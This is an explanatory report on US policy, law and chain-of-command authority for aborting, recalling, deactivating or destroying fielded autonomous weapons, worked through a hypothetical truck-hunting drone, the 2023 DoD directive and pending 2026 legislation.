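# Who can recall, disable or destroy a fielded military autonomous system

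## What it means to stop a weapon after it has been fielded

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons include drones, missiles and guns mounted on ships. The people who activate one may later want to stop it, for example because a ceasefire has begun or because the trucks it was sent to attack have turned out to be buses. Stopping it requires an order from someone with the authority to give one. It usually also requires a radio link and enough time, and a weapon in flight may have neither.

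An autonomous weapon counts as fielded once a force has put it into operational use or made it available for that use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. This definition comes from the main US policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as DoD Directive 3000.09. It includes prototypes if troops use them on operations. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, a secondary title that President Trump authorised in *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register. The directive keeps the old name, as do the statutes until Congress changes them. The House passed a bill to do so in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026).

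The Pentagon plans to bring the armed services' scattered drone efforts under a single Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones already fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most unmanned systems still depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and they crash or drift off course if that link is cut.

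Autonomy appeals to militaries largely because it lets a weapon finish its mission without a communications link. But a stop order normally travels over that link, so the weapon can also finish a mistaken mission when the link is down.

### Who chooses the target

The United States classifies autonomy in weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, with little regard for technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

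A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets and steer itself to the selected one. A fielded example is the Switchblade 600, made by the American firm AeroVironment. It is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target even when the data link failed, but operators largely flew the weapon themselves and gave up control only for the final dive.

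An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system picks its own targets but is designed to let an operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive classes these systems as a subset of autonomous weapons. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last layer of defence against incoming missiles, operates as a supervised system when sailors are watching it and can halt its fire. The U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that can handle the whole sequence on its own, from searching for a threat to judging whether the threat is destroyed.

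Other autonomous weapons are launched with no one in a position to intervene. Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), flies to an area, searches for enemy radars and destroys them. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and Just Security dates the capability to the early 1990s, long before current AI. The brochure lists no means of aborting an attack, but it is a one-page sales sheet, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists.

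IAI also advertises Harpy as "fire and forget", which is a little confusing because a fire-and-forget missile can count as semi-autonomous under the directive. The difference is in what the crew has decided at launch. A missile crew fires at a particular aircraft or column of tanks, and relies on tactics to make it likely that nothing else is in front of the missile's seeker when it switches on. A Harpy crew sends the weapon to look for enemy radars in general. A general type of target is not a "specific target group" in the directive's glossary, so the weapon itself selects which radar to hit.

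Not everyone would count Harpy as a truly autonomous weapon. In the CSIS analysis, Bondar and Mande hold that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. By this they mean a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies a target, and works out how to strike it. The US definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets, which a seeker that homes on radar emissions can do.

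### One weapon, several modes

The same weapon can fall into different categories of autonomy depending on its operating mode. The psychologist John Hawley, in a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), describes a semi-automatic and an automatic mode in Patriot, the American air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prompts the crew and the crew responds. In automatic mode, the system engages without any input from the crew, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

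A Patriot in semi-automatic mode does not fire if its crew fails to respond, but in automatic mode it fires unless someone intervenes.

How hard a weapon is to stop depends on the mode its unit has chosen and the orders it operates under, as well as on the airframe. Some manufacturers now offer a choice of modes. IAI sells the Mini Harpy, a 50-kilogram loitering munition, with either a human in the loop or fully autonomous operation. In other cases, policy keeps a human in control of a weapon that could operate alone. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole attack mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still decides whether to engage or abort, according to Just Security.

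### Five ways to stop it

A Department of Defense directive requires clear procedures for operators to "activate and deactivate system functions", but its glossary has no entry for abort, recall or command destruction, which are quite different acts.

To abort is to end one attack while the system stays in operation. Harop, a long-range relative of Harpy, works under remote human control, and its operators can abort an attack, according to IAI's *HAROP* (2025). A recall goes further by ordering a system to leave its mission and return or hold.

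Deactivation switches off the system, or only its weapon functions, so that it can no longer use force. For a gun on a ship's deck, cutting the power is more or less enough. A drone in flight is harder to deactivate because it still has to come down somewhere after its warhead is disarmed, and stopping its engine brings it down immediately.

Command destruction means destroying one's own system, either by sending it a signal or by firing on it. Withdrawal from service is instead a decision that forces may no longer use a whole type of system, or one version of its software.

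To stop a single weapon during a mission, a force usually needs someone with the authority to stop it, a working signal, a machine that responds to the signal, and enough time.

The person who orders a fielded weapon to be stopped must have stop authority, the recognised power to order an abort, recall, deactivation or command destruction. That person may be the operator at the controls or a commander several levels up. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how a military may use force, also affect the decision.

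A stop command is the signal that carries the order to stop to the system. It cannot arrive during lost link, when the system no longer receives its operator's signals. Hills, distance or an enemy jamming the link with noise can cause this. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so a force also has to worry about stop commands it never sent.

A stop command works only if the weapon's software accepts it when it arrives, and some weapons take no further instructions once they begin their final dive. Designers can partly compensate for a lost link with a keep-alive signal, a repeated message whose absence for a set time triggers a pre-programmed action, such as flying home.

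How much time a force needs depends on the kind of stop. An abort can succeed with only seconds left. A recall needs enough fuel or battery for the weapon to reach a place where it can safely land or wait. Shooting down one's own drone requires no link to the drone and no response from it, so it is the natural last resort when the drone has stopped responding. But it requires another weapon within range, permission to fire it, and ground below where a wreck with a live warhead can fall.

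Withdrawing a weapon from service means ordering units not to use it. The order may take hours or days to reach all of them, and it does not stop a drone already in the air, which someone has to recall separately.

### A drone, a box and a bus convoy

One example is an imaginary armed propeller drone that can land and fly again. It flies at 30 metres per second for up to 60 minutes. Its task is to find and attack military trucks inside a box 5 km by 5 km. Its operator is at the drone's base, 40 km from the middle of the box. Because "military trucks" is a general type of target, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is operator-supervised while the link holds and the operator can intervene. Some real weapons can fly longer and farther. IAI gives the Mini Harpy an endurance of at least 80 minutes and a range of 100 km, and the Harop can stay up for nine hours.

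At 30 metres per second, the drone takes about 22 minutes to fly the 40 km to the box, and in still air the return takes just as long. It can therefore be recalled to base only while at least 22 minutes of endurance remain, which means until about minute 38. That leaves about 16 minutes in which it can search and still return, followed by 22 minutes in which it can keep searching but can no longer reach base.

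Now a convoy of civilian buses drives into the box. What the operator can do depends on the minute, even if the link is perfect:

| Minutes after launch | Where the drone is | Abort | Recall | Deactivation or command destruction by signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 22 | On its way to the box | No attack to abort yet | To base, at any moment | Possible; a wreck falls along the route |
| 22 to 38 | Searching the box | Possible until the drone stops accepting commands | To base, or to a holding point outside the box | Possible; a wreck falls in or near the box |
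| 38 to 59 | Searching the box | As before | To a holding point or emergency landing place only | As before |
| 59 to 60 | Searching, almost out of energy | As before | From the middle, too late even to leave the box | Possible, but the drone comes down within a minute anyway |

Suppose the buses arrive at minute 30, travelling at 50 km/h, and need six minutes to cross the box. To keep them safe, the operator can send the drone to wait just outside the box and bring it back at minute 36, but that leaves less than two minutes of searching before it has to turn for home.

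If they arrive at minute 45, the same pause is still available, and about nine minutes of flight remain after it. No order can get the drone back to base by then, but the operator can still influence where it comes down and whether its warhead is live when it does.

Wind can change all these times considerably. With a steady wind of 10 metres per second blowing from the base towards the box, the drone arrives after 17 minutes and needs 33 to return. The latest time to recall it to base moves from minute 38 to just before minute 27. An operator using the still-air figure could order the drone home up to 11 minutes too late for it to reach the base.

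These cases are easier because the drone has not yet picked out a bus. Once it has, the time left to stop it depends on how far away the bus is. The drone covers one kilometre in 33 seconds, and even from the opposite corner of the box it arrives in just under four minutes. Within that time someone has to notice the mistake, someone with stop authority has to decide, and the command has to reach the drone before it stops accepting commands. By then the operator needs a way to abort the attack or disarm the warhead, and the 22-minute return flight no longer matters.

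The table covers only cases where the operator is allowed to give the order and the drone receives it. Neither is certain with a real weapon. The remaining questions are who may order the stop, whether the order can take effect given the link, the machine and the time left, and who is accountable if the drone hits the buses anyway.

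## What US policy requires a weapon to allow

Nobody can order a weapon to stop unless its makers have built in a way to stop it. For US forces, the main rules on this are in DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive is an internal order, so the department can replace it without a vote in Congress. A deputy secretary of defence approved both the 2012 and 2023 versions.

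### Which version is in force

The latest public version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023, but it should have been updated by now. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Section 3(a) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year.

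No report of a new version of the directive had appeared by 2 December 2026. On that day Vincent described a Pentagon memo that set many deadlines for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, but none for a revised directive. This omission is weak evidence, since the memo was about the command, and the department may have finished a revision without releasing it. Still, the 2023 version is the best available guide to current policy.

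The presidential memorandum also directly requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and that no supplier can disable a system troops depend on. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not specify who acts or how fast, so it covers both aborting an attack and patching the software a week later.

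The updated directive must also ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That could lead to a rule on who may stop a weapon, but the memorandum does not require one.

### Limits the weapon must keep to

Under the 2023 directive, commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate levels", and the requirement does not specify when the judgment must take place. A commander who chooses the area, the hour and the type of target before launch has exercised judgment, even if nobody can communicate with the weapon afterwards. So this general standard does not by itself require a means of stopping the weapon in flight.

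Under paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b), a weapon should complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, the weapon itself must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is the closest the directive comes to a compulsory stop.

The imaginary truck-hunting drone from the previous section has to break off or check with its operator if the truck it is chasing leaves the search box. If the link is down, it cannot check, so it has to break off.

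The civilian buses are a harder case. When they drive into the box, the drone is still within its time and area limits. The clause stops it only if the commander's constraints also covered civilian traffic and the drone can recognise a bus. A ceasefire announced after launch does not put the drone outside its time and area limits either.

The clause on "commander and operator intentions" does not require a channel for sending the weapon new limits, although the phrase could be read to include intentions that change during the mission. Officials check this requirement against the weapon's design before development starts, when they can only judge whether the weapon will keep to limits that someone sets for it.

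The 2012 version, which the Department of Defense amended in 2017, had a narrower clause that covered only the time frame. But it required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, whereas the 2023 text requires only "sufficient confidence". The change probably just reflects a more realistic view of what testing can achieve.

### Is there a general off switch?

Paragraph 1.2.a.(3)(c) requires the interface of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to provide trained operators with clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions. It does not specify which functions the operator must be able to switch off, or require the procedure to work at a distance after launch. A munition that its crew can switch off only while it is in the launcher could arguably comply.

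The "Governable" principle comes closer to requiring a general off switch. It is one of five ethical principles for AI that the defence secretary adopted in February 2020 and that the 2023 directive incorporates. It commits the department to building AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Read broadly, it would require that someone be able to switch off any AI weapon in the field.

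The directive gives the broad reading a fair amount of support. It makes the principles binding on the design, development, deployment and use of AI in these weapons. Before development begins, senior officials must verify plans for meeting the principles, and before fielding they must verify that the weapon is consistent with them. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as space, must follow them too. The word "deployed" also makes it hard to argue that the principle applies only in the laboratory.

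Even so, the broad reading is too broad, partly because the principle covers only AI. The directive treats only some autonomous weapons as having AI, and several of its requirements begin with "for systems incorporating AI capabilities". Harpy, whose design dates from the early 1990s, could well fall outside the principle. The glossary does not define AI, so the boundary is unclear.

The principle also applies only to unintended behaviour, such as a drone attacking buses instead of trucks. If a drone attacks the right trucks ten minutes after a ceasefire, its commander may badly want to stop it, but it is doing what its designers intended.

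The principle also does not specify who must be able to deactivate the system, or when. A programme office that can ground a whole fleet after a bad strike has some ability to deactivate deployed systems, and so does a weapon that disarms itself when it detects a fault. Neither ability lets the operator call off an attack in progress.

The directive's categories also count against the broad reading. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, and only their definition includes an operator's ability to end an engagement. If every AI weapon needed a live override, every autonomous weapon with AI would be operator-supervised, and the distinction would matter only for weapons without AI. That is possible, but it would be odd in a policy that devotes so much space to AI.

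The more plausible reading is that the policy requires developers to provide some way to shut down an AI weapon if it misbehaves. The method need not be a signal that an operator can send at any point in the mission.

### Checks before development and before fielding

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

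Reviewers check the two main stopping clauses at different times. Before development, they verify that the weapon is designed to keep engagements within the intended limits, and to end an engagement or seek operator input if it cannot. Before fielding, they verify that operators have clear procedures to deactivate system functions. The fielding checklist does not repeat the first check, but it requires testing how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

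Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour found in operation, and a monitoring regime must be in place. The directive does not define "timely" in hours or days.

If the drone's software keeps mistaking buses for trucks, rapid reprogramming could do more good than an abort button because it would protect every later convoy. It would not protect a convoy that a drone is already diving towards.

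Many weapons are exempt from this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed unmanned vehicles, provided they target only equipment, not people. For bases and crewed platforms, the threat must also be a "time-critical or saturation" attack. The Phalanx gun qualifies when sailors are supervising it. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack, are also exempt.

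So a defensive weapon can get approval more easily if a human is able to intervene. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that nobody can recall, but any that use lethal force must pass the senior review.

Under paragraph 4.2, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of four senior officials requests it. The waiver covers section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, which set out the review, but not the design rules in paragraph 1.2.a or the AI principles. A weapon fielded under a waiver must therefore still have clear deactivation procedures, although the three senior officials who conduct the review do not have to verify that it does.

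The 2012 version had a similar waiver, but it did not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to ensure that legal reviews take place, so the practical difference may be small.

### What the directive leaves out

The 2023 directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons (paragraph 1.1.b).

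Excluding ordinary artillery shells makes sense, since nobody can call one back. Excluding unarmed platforms is harder to justify. A scout drone that finds targets and sends their coordinates to a gun crew can contribute to a mistaken strike, yet the directive does not require that its operator be able to switch it off. Mines are also excluded, although a mine can wait a long time for a target and its owner may well want to disarm it in the meantime. Other rules may cover these systems.

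For the weapons it does cover, the directive does not specify who has the authority to stop them. It repeatedly refers to "commanders and operators" together, without specifying whose decision prevails if they disagree. Combatant commanders must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval, and with the rules of engagement, but that duty does not include a procedure for ordering a weapon to stop.

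### The old rule on lost communications

Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the 2012 directive covered semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon was not to "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2017 amendment changed only titles and references, so this rule stood until January 2023.

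The 2023 version has no equivalent. Degraded communications now appear only in the glossary, which lists them with jamming and spoofing as possible causes of a "failure". Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but according to the glossary this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

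This deletion matters less than it might seem to, because the old rule did not require a weapon to stop when it lost its link. A drone could still attack a target its operator had already picked. Earlier versions of the Switchblade did this and would have complied. The rule also did not apply to autonomous weapons such as Harpy.

Under the 2012 text, a weapon that fell outside the rule could still go to three senior officials for approval, so the rule was not quite an absolute ban. The 2023 text works in much the same way. A drone meant to start choosing its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it does not qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and needs senior review.

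The main loss is a rule that engineers could easily test. They could cut the link on a test range and watch whether the drone went after a new target. Under the current text, they have to work out from the definitions that such behaviour changes the weapon's category and therefore who must approve it.

### Two bills with stronger rules

In June 2026 two senators introduced bills that would put requirements of this kind into law. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June, and Adam Schiff of California introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June. Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

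| Text | If the weapon cannot keep to its limits | Means of stopping it | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive | End the engagement or seek operator input; covers time only | Procedures to deactivate system functions | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms may not choose new targets |
| 2023 directive | The same, but covers time, area and other constraints | The same, plus the "Governable" principle for AI | No specific rule |
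| Kelly bill | No separate rule | Mechanisms to intervene in or terminate the use of force, with qualifiers | Fail-safes to enable manual control, with qualifiers |
| Schiff bill | End the engagement until an operator and a commander have evaluated it | Procedures to terminate and disable all weapon functions | Rule of 2012, extended to autonomous weapons |

Kelly's bill would go well beyond the directive by requiring autonomous weapons to have mechanisms that let commanders or operators "intervene in or terminate the use of force" during a mission. But the secretary would have to ensure this only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design".

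The second qualifier, "appropriate," is more troubling because a manufacturer could design a munition without a radio receiver and then argue that an override is not appropriate for that design. Under "practicable," one could at least ask whether adding a receiver would have been feasible.

The same two qualifiers apply to the bill's rule on jamming. Weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms "to enable manual control" when they are degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack. On a warship, that could mean a sailor taking over a gun at its mount, but manual control of a drone 40 km away normally depends on the same link that the enemy is jamming. Without some qualifier, many drones might be unable to meet the requirement, which may be why the drafters included one.

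The bill would also require the department's director of operational testing to certify that an autonomous weapon "allows for ultimate human responsibility" before the department fielded it, if the weapon can select and engage targets without human supervision. The review would have to include an independent team attacking the system under realistic conditions, with jamming and spoofing. The certification clause does not contain the word "practicable", and the bill has no waiver for urgent need.

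However, the definition of "ultimate human responsibility" includes the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, again with the qualifier "when appropriate given system design". The testing director could therefore still certify a weapon without an override if the director accepted that an override was inappropriate for its design.

Schiff's bill is stricter than the directive. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets, among other tasks. It would require clear procedures for trained operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". A weapon that could not keep to its permitted time, area and targets would have to stop the engagement until both an operator and a commander had completed an evaluation. Under the directive, it can instead seek operator input and then continue. Neither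 of the bill's two requirements has a "practicable" qualifier.

A disabling command may not reach the weapon, even if the procedure for disabling it is clear. Section 3(f) of the bill addresses lost communications by reviving the 2012 rule and extending it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. A weapon that lost communications could not attack individual targets, specific groups or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

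It is unclear how this would apply to the truck-hunting drone. Before launch, its operator chose military trucks as a type of target but did not choose any particular truck. On a strict reading, nobody selected the individual trucks, so the drone must stop attacking once its link fails. On a looser reading, choosing the type is enough, so the drone may continue.

The wording gives some support to both readings. The drafters added "general classes" and "specific types" to the old list, which suggests that an operator can select a whole type in advance. But people always choose some type of target before they launch an autonomous weapon. If that were enough, the rule would hardly restrict autonomous weapons, and there would have been little reason to extend it to them. Before anyone could test a drone against the rule, Congress would need to settle which reading applies and whether a weapon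 built without any link can "lose" communications.

### The defence bill for 2027

These ideas have a better chance of becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June and reported it to the full Senate on 15 June as S. 4784, according to *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) from the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor.

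The Senate committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the provisions largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's stated aims include "maximizing autonomy" and setting requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons.

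The committee also adopted a measure from Kelly on "ultimate human responsibility", according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Another provision would bar using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to bill text quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee's summary also lists a mandatory review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

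None of these accounts quotes a requirement for an abort mechanism or a rule on lost communications. If Kelly's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" becomes law together with Kelly's definition, the ability to terminate the use of force would become part of a legal standard, though probably with the qualifier "when appropriate given system design". If only the phrase becomes law, the department would have a lot of room to decide what it means.

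If Congress put even the general phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a statute, only Congress could remove it. The phrase has been department policy since 2012, and the department can drop a policy by issuing a new directive.

ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger safeguards, considers the House draft weaker on this point. Its *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* notes that the House draft calls for updates to the department's policies on autonomous weapons, but argues that it does not strengthen the requirements for human oversight and control.

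The two chambers must agree on one text before the bill can go to the president. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House bill, H.R. 8800, along with material from the committee and floor stages, but no compromise or final text. The Senate committee's wording is therefore still a proposal, which negotiators may change or drop.

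## Who may order a US system to stop during a mission

The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to have deactivation procedures, but it does not assign anyone the job of ordering a stop. The authority to do so therefore comes from the ordinary chain of command, in which someone who can direct a weapon's mission can normally also end it.

### From the president to the operator

Under federal law, the operational chain of command runs from the president to the defence secretary and then to the combatant commander. Below the combatant commander, a joint force commander may run a campaign, with separate commanders for its air, land and sea forces. The chain then continues to the commander of the unit that flies the drone, the mission commander for a flight or group of flights, and the operator. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is outside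 this chain and can pass on a president's stop order but cannot originate one.

Anyone in the chain of command can order a stop to the weapons under their control, but in practice who does so depends on how much time there is. The imaginary truck-hunting drone from the first section can reach a bus at the far corner of its search box in less than four minutes. The president could lawfully order it home, but the drone would reach the bus before anyone could brief the president. Only the operator or the mission commander is likely to act in time to stop it.

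Only the president can order the launch of nuclear weapons or rescind that order, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). The directive on autonomous weapons does not reserve the equivalent decisions for the president.

### Operational and tactical control

Two commanders can have different kinds of authority over the same drone unit. Operational control is the authority to direct a force in all aspects of its military operations. It does not automatically extend to the force's logistics, discipline or internal organisation. Tactical control is narrower and covers how a force is used within a mission or task it already has.

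Either tactical or operational control should be enough to call off an attack. A commander with tactical control for one night's strikes can abort a strike or order the drones to return. The commander with operational control would normally decide whether to take the unit off the operation altogether.

US air defence is the nearest precedent for autonomous weapons, because its crews have worked with automatic engagement for decades and the service that owns a missile often does not control when it is fired. Army commanders always keep command of the Army's Patriot batteries, but an area air defence commander controls when they fire, because their missiles fly through airspace that every service's aircraft use. That commander is usually the head of the joint air component and may well come from the Air Force.

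A Patriot battalion commander may have to stop firing on the order of a general from another service. To make this work, the Army seats its own fire control officer beside the commander who can authorise engagements. A drone unit that flies missions for other units would need a similar arrangement.

### How rules of engagement move the decision

US rules of engagement cover continuing an engagement as well as starting one. A change in the rules can therefore remove permission for an attack already under way, but someone still has to get a stop command to the weapon.

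The rules also set the level at which someone may authorise an engagement. In a region without active fighting, the combatant commander may let only the area air defence commander decide. Once hostilities begin or are imminent, the decision can pass to regional or sector commanders. It can go lower still for some targets:

| Target | Who can normally authorise an engagement |
|---|---|
| Cruise missiles and drones | The short-range air-defence unit that fires |
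| Ballistic missiles | The surface-to-air missile unit that fires |
| Enemy aircraft | A sector commander or someone higher |

Authority moves down when there is little time to decide. It stays higher for aircraft largely because a mistake could kill a friendly crew.

Commanders also choose how closely to supervise the firing unit. Under centralised control, the unit must ask permission for each target. Under decentralised control, it can engage on its own within the rules, while a higher headquarters watches and intervenes only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly aircraft.

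A third mode is called "autonomous operations", where "autonomous" describes the unit rather than its missiles. The mode begins when a firing unit loses all communications with its headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for its fire, under the existing rules and the last orders received.

If a missile battery's radios fail, the officer on site can still order it to stop, but a drone that has lost its link has no officer on board to give that order.

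### "Hold fire" and "cease fire"

Air defenders have several orders for stopping an engagement, which differ in what happens to missiles already launched. "Engage hold" applies only to Patriot and THAAD, the Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles at higher altitudes.

| Order | What it stops | Missiles already in flight | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Firing, as an emergency measure | The unit must prevent an intercept if technically possible | To protect friendly or neutral aircraft |
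| Cease fire, or cease engagement | The firing sequence against one target; tracking may continue | They may continue to the target | To keep two weapons from engaging the same target |
| Engage hold | Automatic engagement of one target | They may continue to the target | To avoid a redundant shot |

"Hold fire" covers missiles in flight, but it does not require the unit to destroy them. Steering a missile away from its target would also satisfy the order, though a self-destruct command may be the simplest method if the missile has one. Because the order includes the words "if technically possible", it does not oblige manufacturers to build in such a command.

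If a drone force borrowed these terms unchanged, people could die because an officer used the wrong one. An officer who saw the buses and called "cease fire" would stop further launches against the target, but a loitering munition already on its way could continue. To stop it, the officer would need to call "hold fire", and the munition would have to be able to receive and carry out that order.

"Hold fire" is also easy to confuse with "weapons hold", a standing status that commanders set for an area and a period. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a proper order from above. The usual status, "weapons tight", allows fire at targets the unit has identified as hostile. "Weapons free" allows fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Changing the status from free to hold limits what a unit may fire at next, but does not order it to bring back a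 missile already fired.

The definitions of these orders do not set a minimum rank for giving them. The orders are used to control engagements case by case, so they normally come from the commander who can authorise an engagement, or from staff acting for that commander.

### One clearance, several attacks

Close air support, in which aircraft attack an enemy near friendly troops, is another precedent. A joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who works with the ground unit, clears the pilot to release weapons. The ground commander delegates that authority to the controller, who may be a sergeant. The controller can also abort the attack.

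Under the loosest of the three types of control, the controller can give a single clearance for several attacks within one engagement, subject to restrictions that the controller sets. The controller keeps the authority to abort throughout.

This is fairly similar to launching an autonomous weapon into a box and monitoring it. The important difference is that a pilot hears and understands the abort call, and can refuse to drop a bomb even without one. With an autonomous weapon, the call has to reach an operator who can turn it into a command the machine accepts.

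### Why it is easier to stop than to start

US forces often require a fairly senior person to approve an attack but let much more junior people stop it. On Army firing ranges, anyone who sees something unsafe can call a cease-fire. The reasoning is that a mistaken stop usually means a missed opportunity, while a mistaken shot can kill someone and cannot be undone.

In general, more people can stop a shot than can start one. This is true even in decentralised air defence, where a junior crew may start an engagement without asking. The crew can hold fire if it doubts the target, and a more senior headquarters monitors the engagement and can stop it if the crew does not.

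The case for letting anyone stop a system is also weaker for defensive weapons. If a sailor wrongly halts a Phalanx gun while a missile is closing on the ship, the result may be far worse than a lost opportunity. A rule that anyone may stop the gun would make sense during maintenance in port, but much less sense under attack.

Authority to stop one's own weapon does not extend to someone else's. A drone operator can press the abort button without consulting a general. A lieutenant in a neighbouring infantry unit may see the mistake sooner but has no command authority over the operator. The lieutenant can only warn the operator or ask for a stop, though the operator should take this seriously.

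### The safety officer on the test range

At US missile and rocket test ranges, by contrast, a safety officer independent of the team running the test tracks the vehicle and controls the destruct command. If the vehicle crosses safety limits the range set before launch, the officer can destroy it even if the test team wants the flight to continue. On some newer rockets, an onboard computer makes this decision.

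The safety officer's independence matters because everyone else wants the flight to succeed. In a combat mission, the operator, the mission commander and the combatant commander all have an interest in the attack succeeding. They also have good reasons to avoid killing civilians, but no one in the chain of command has the sole job of ending the flight if it goes wrong.

Operational weapons may also lack destruct equipment. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, a blog post by the technology company Amida, quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says that missiles on test flights during the Cold War usually carried explosives that could be set off by remote control. He says the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear missiles, refused to put such a device on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviets might learn to trigger it.

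The same worry applies to a fleet of drones, since a common destruct code would let a commander, or an enemy who stole the code, bring them all down at once. This is a reason to protect the command carefully, and perhaps to give each drone its own code, but it does not show that no weapon should have a destruct command. Losing a few cheap drones to a false signal is much less serious than losing a nuclear deterrent.

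### Two forces that shot down their own drones

The United States shot down one of its own MQ-9 Reaper drones over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009, after losing control of it on a combat mission. The Reaper is a large drone that a crew flies remotely, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but a crew that has lost control of one faces much the same problem as a crew trying to stop an autonomous weapon.

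The drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace. A crewed Air Force aircraft brought it down in a remote part of northern Afghanistan, where it hit a mountainside, according to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009). The statement, issued the same day, noted no reports of civilian injuries or damage to civilian property.

An F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder air-to-air missile at the Reaper, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and its controllers in the United States had repeatedly failed to regain control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. That article, which draws on a New York Times report about military documents released by WikiLeaks, describes the fighter from Bagram Airfield as a last resort.

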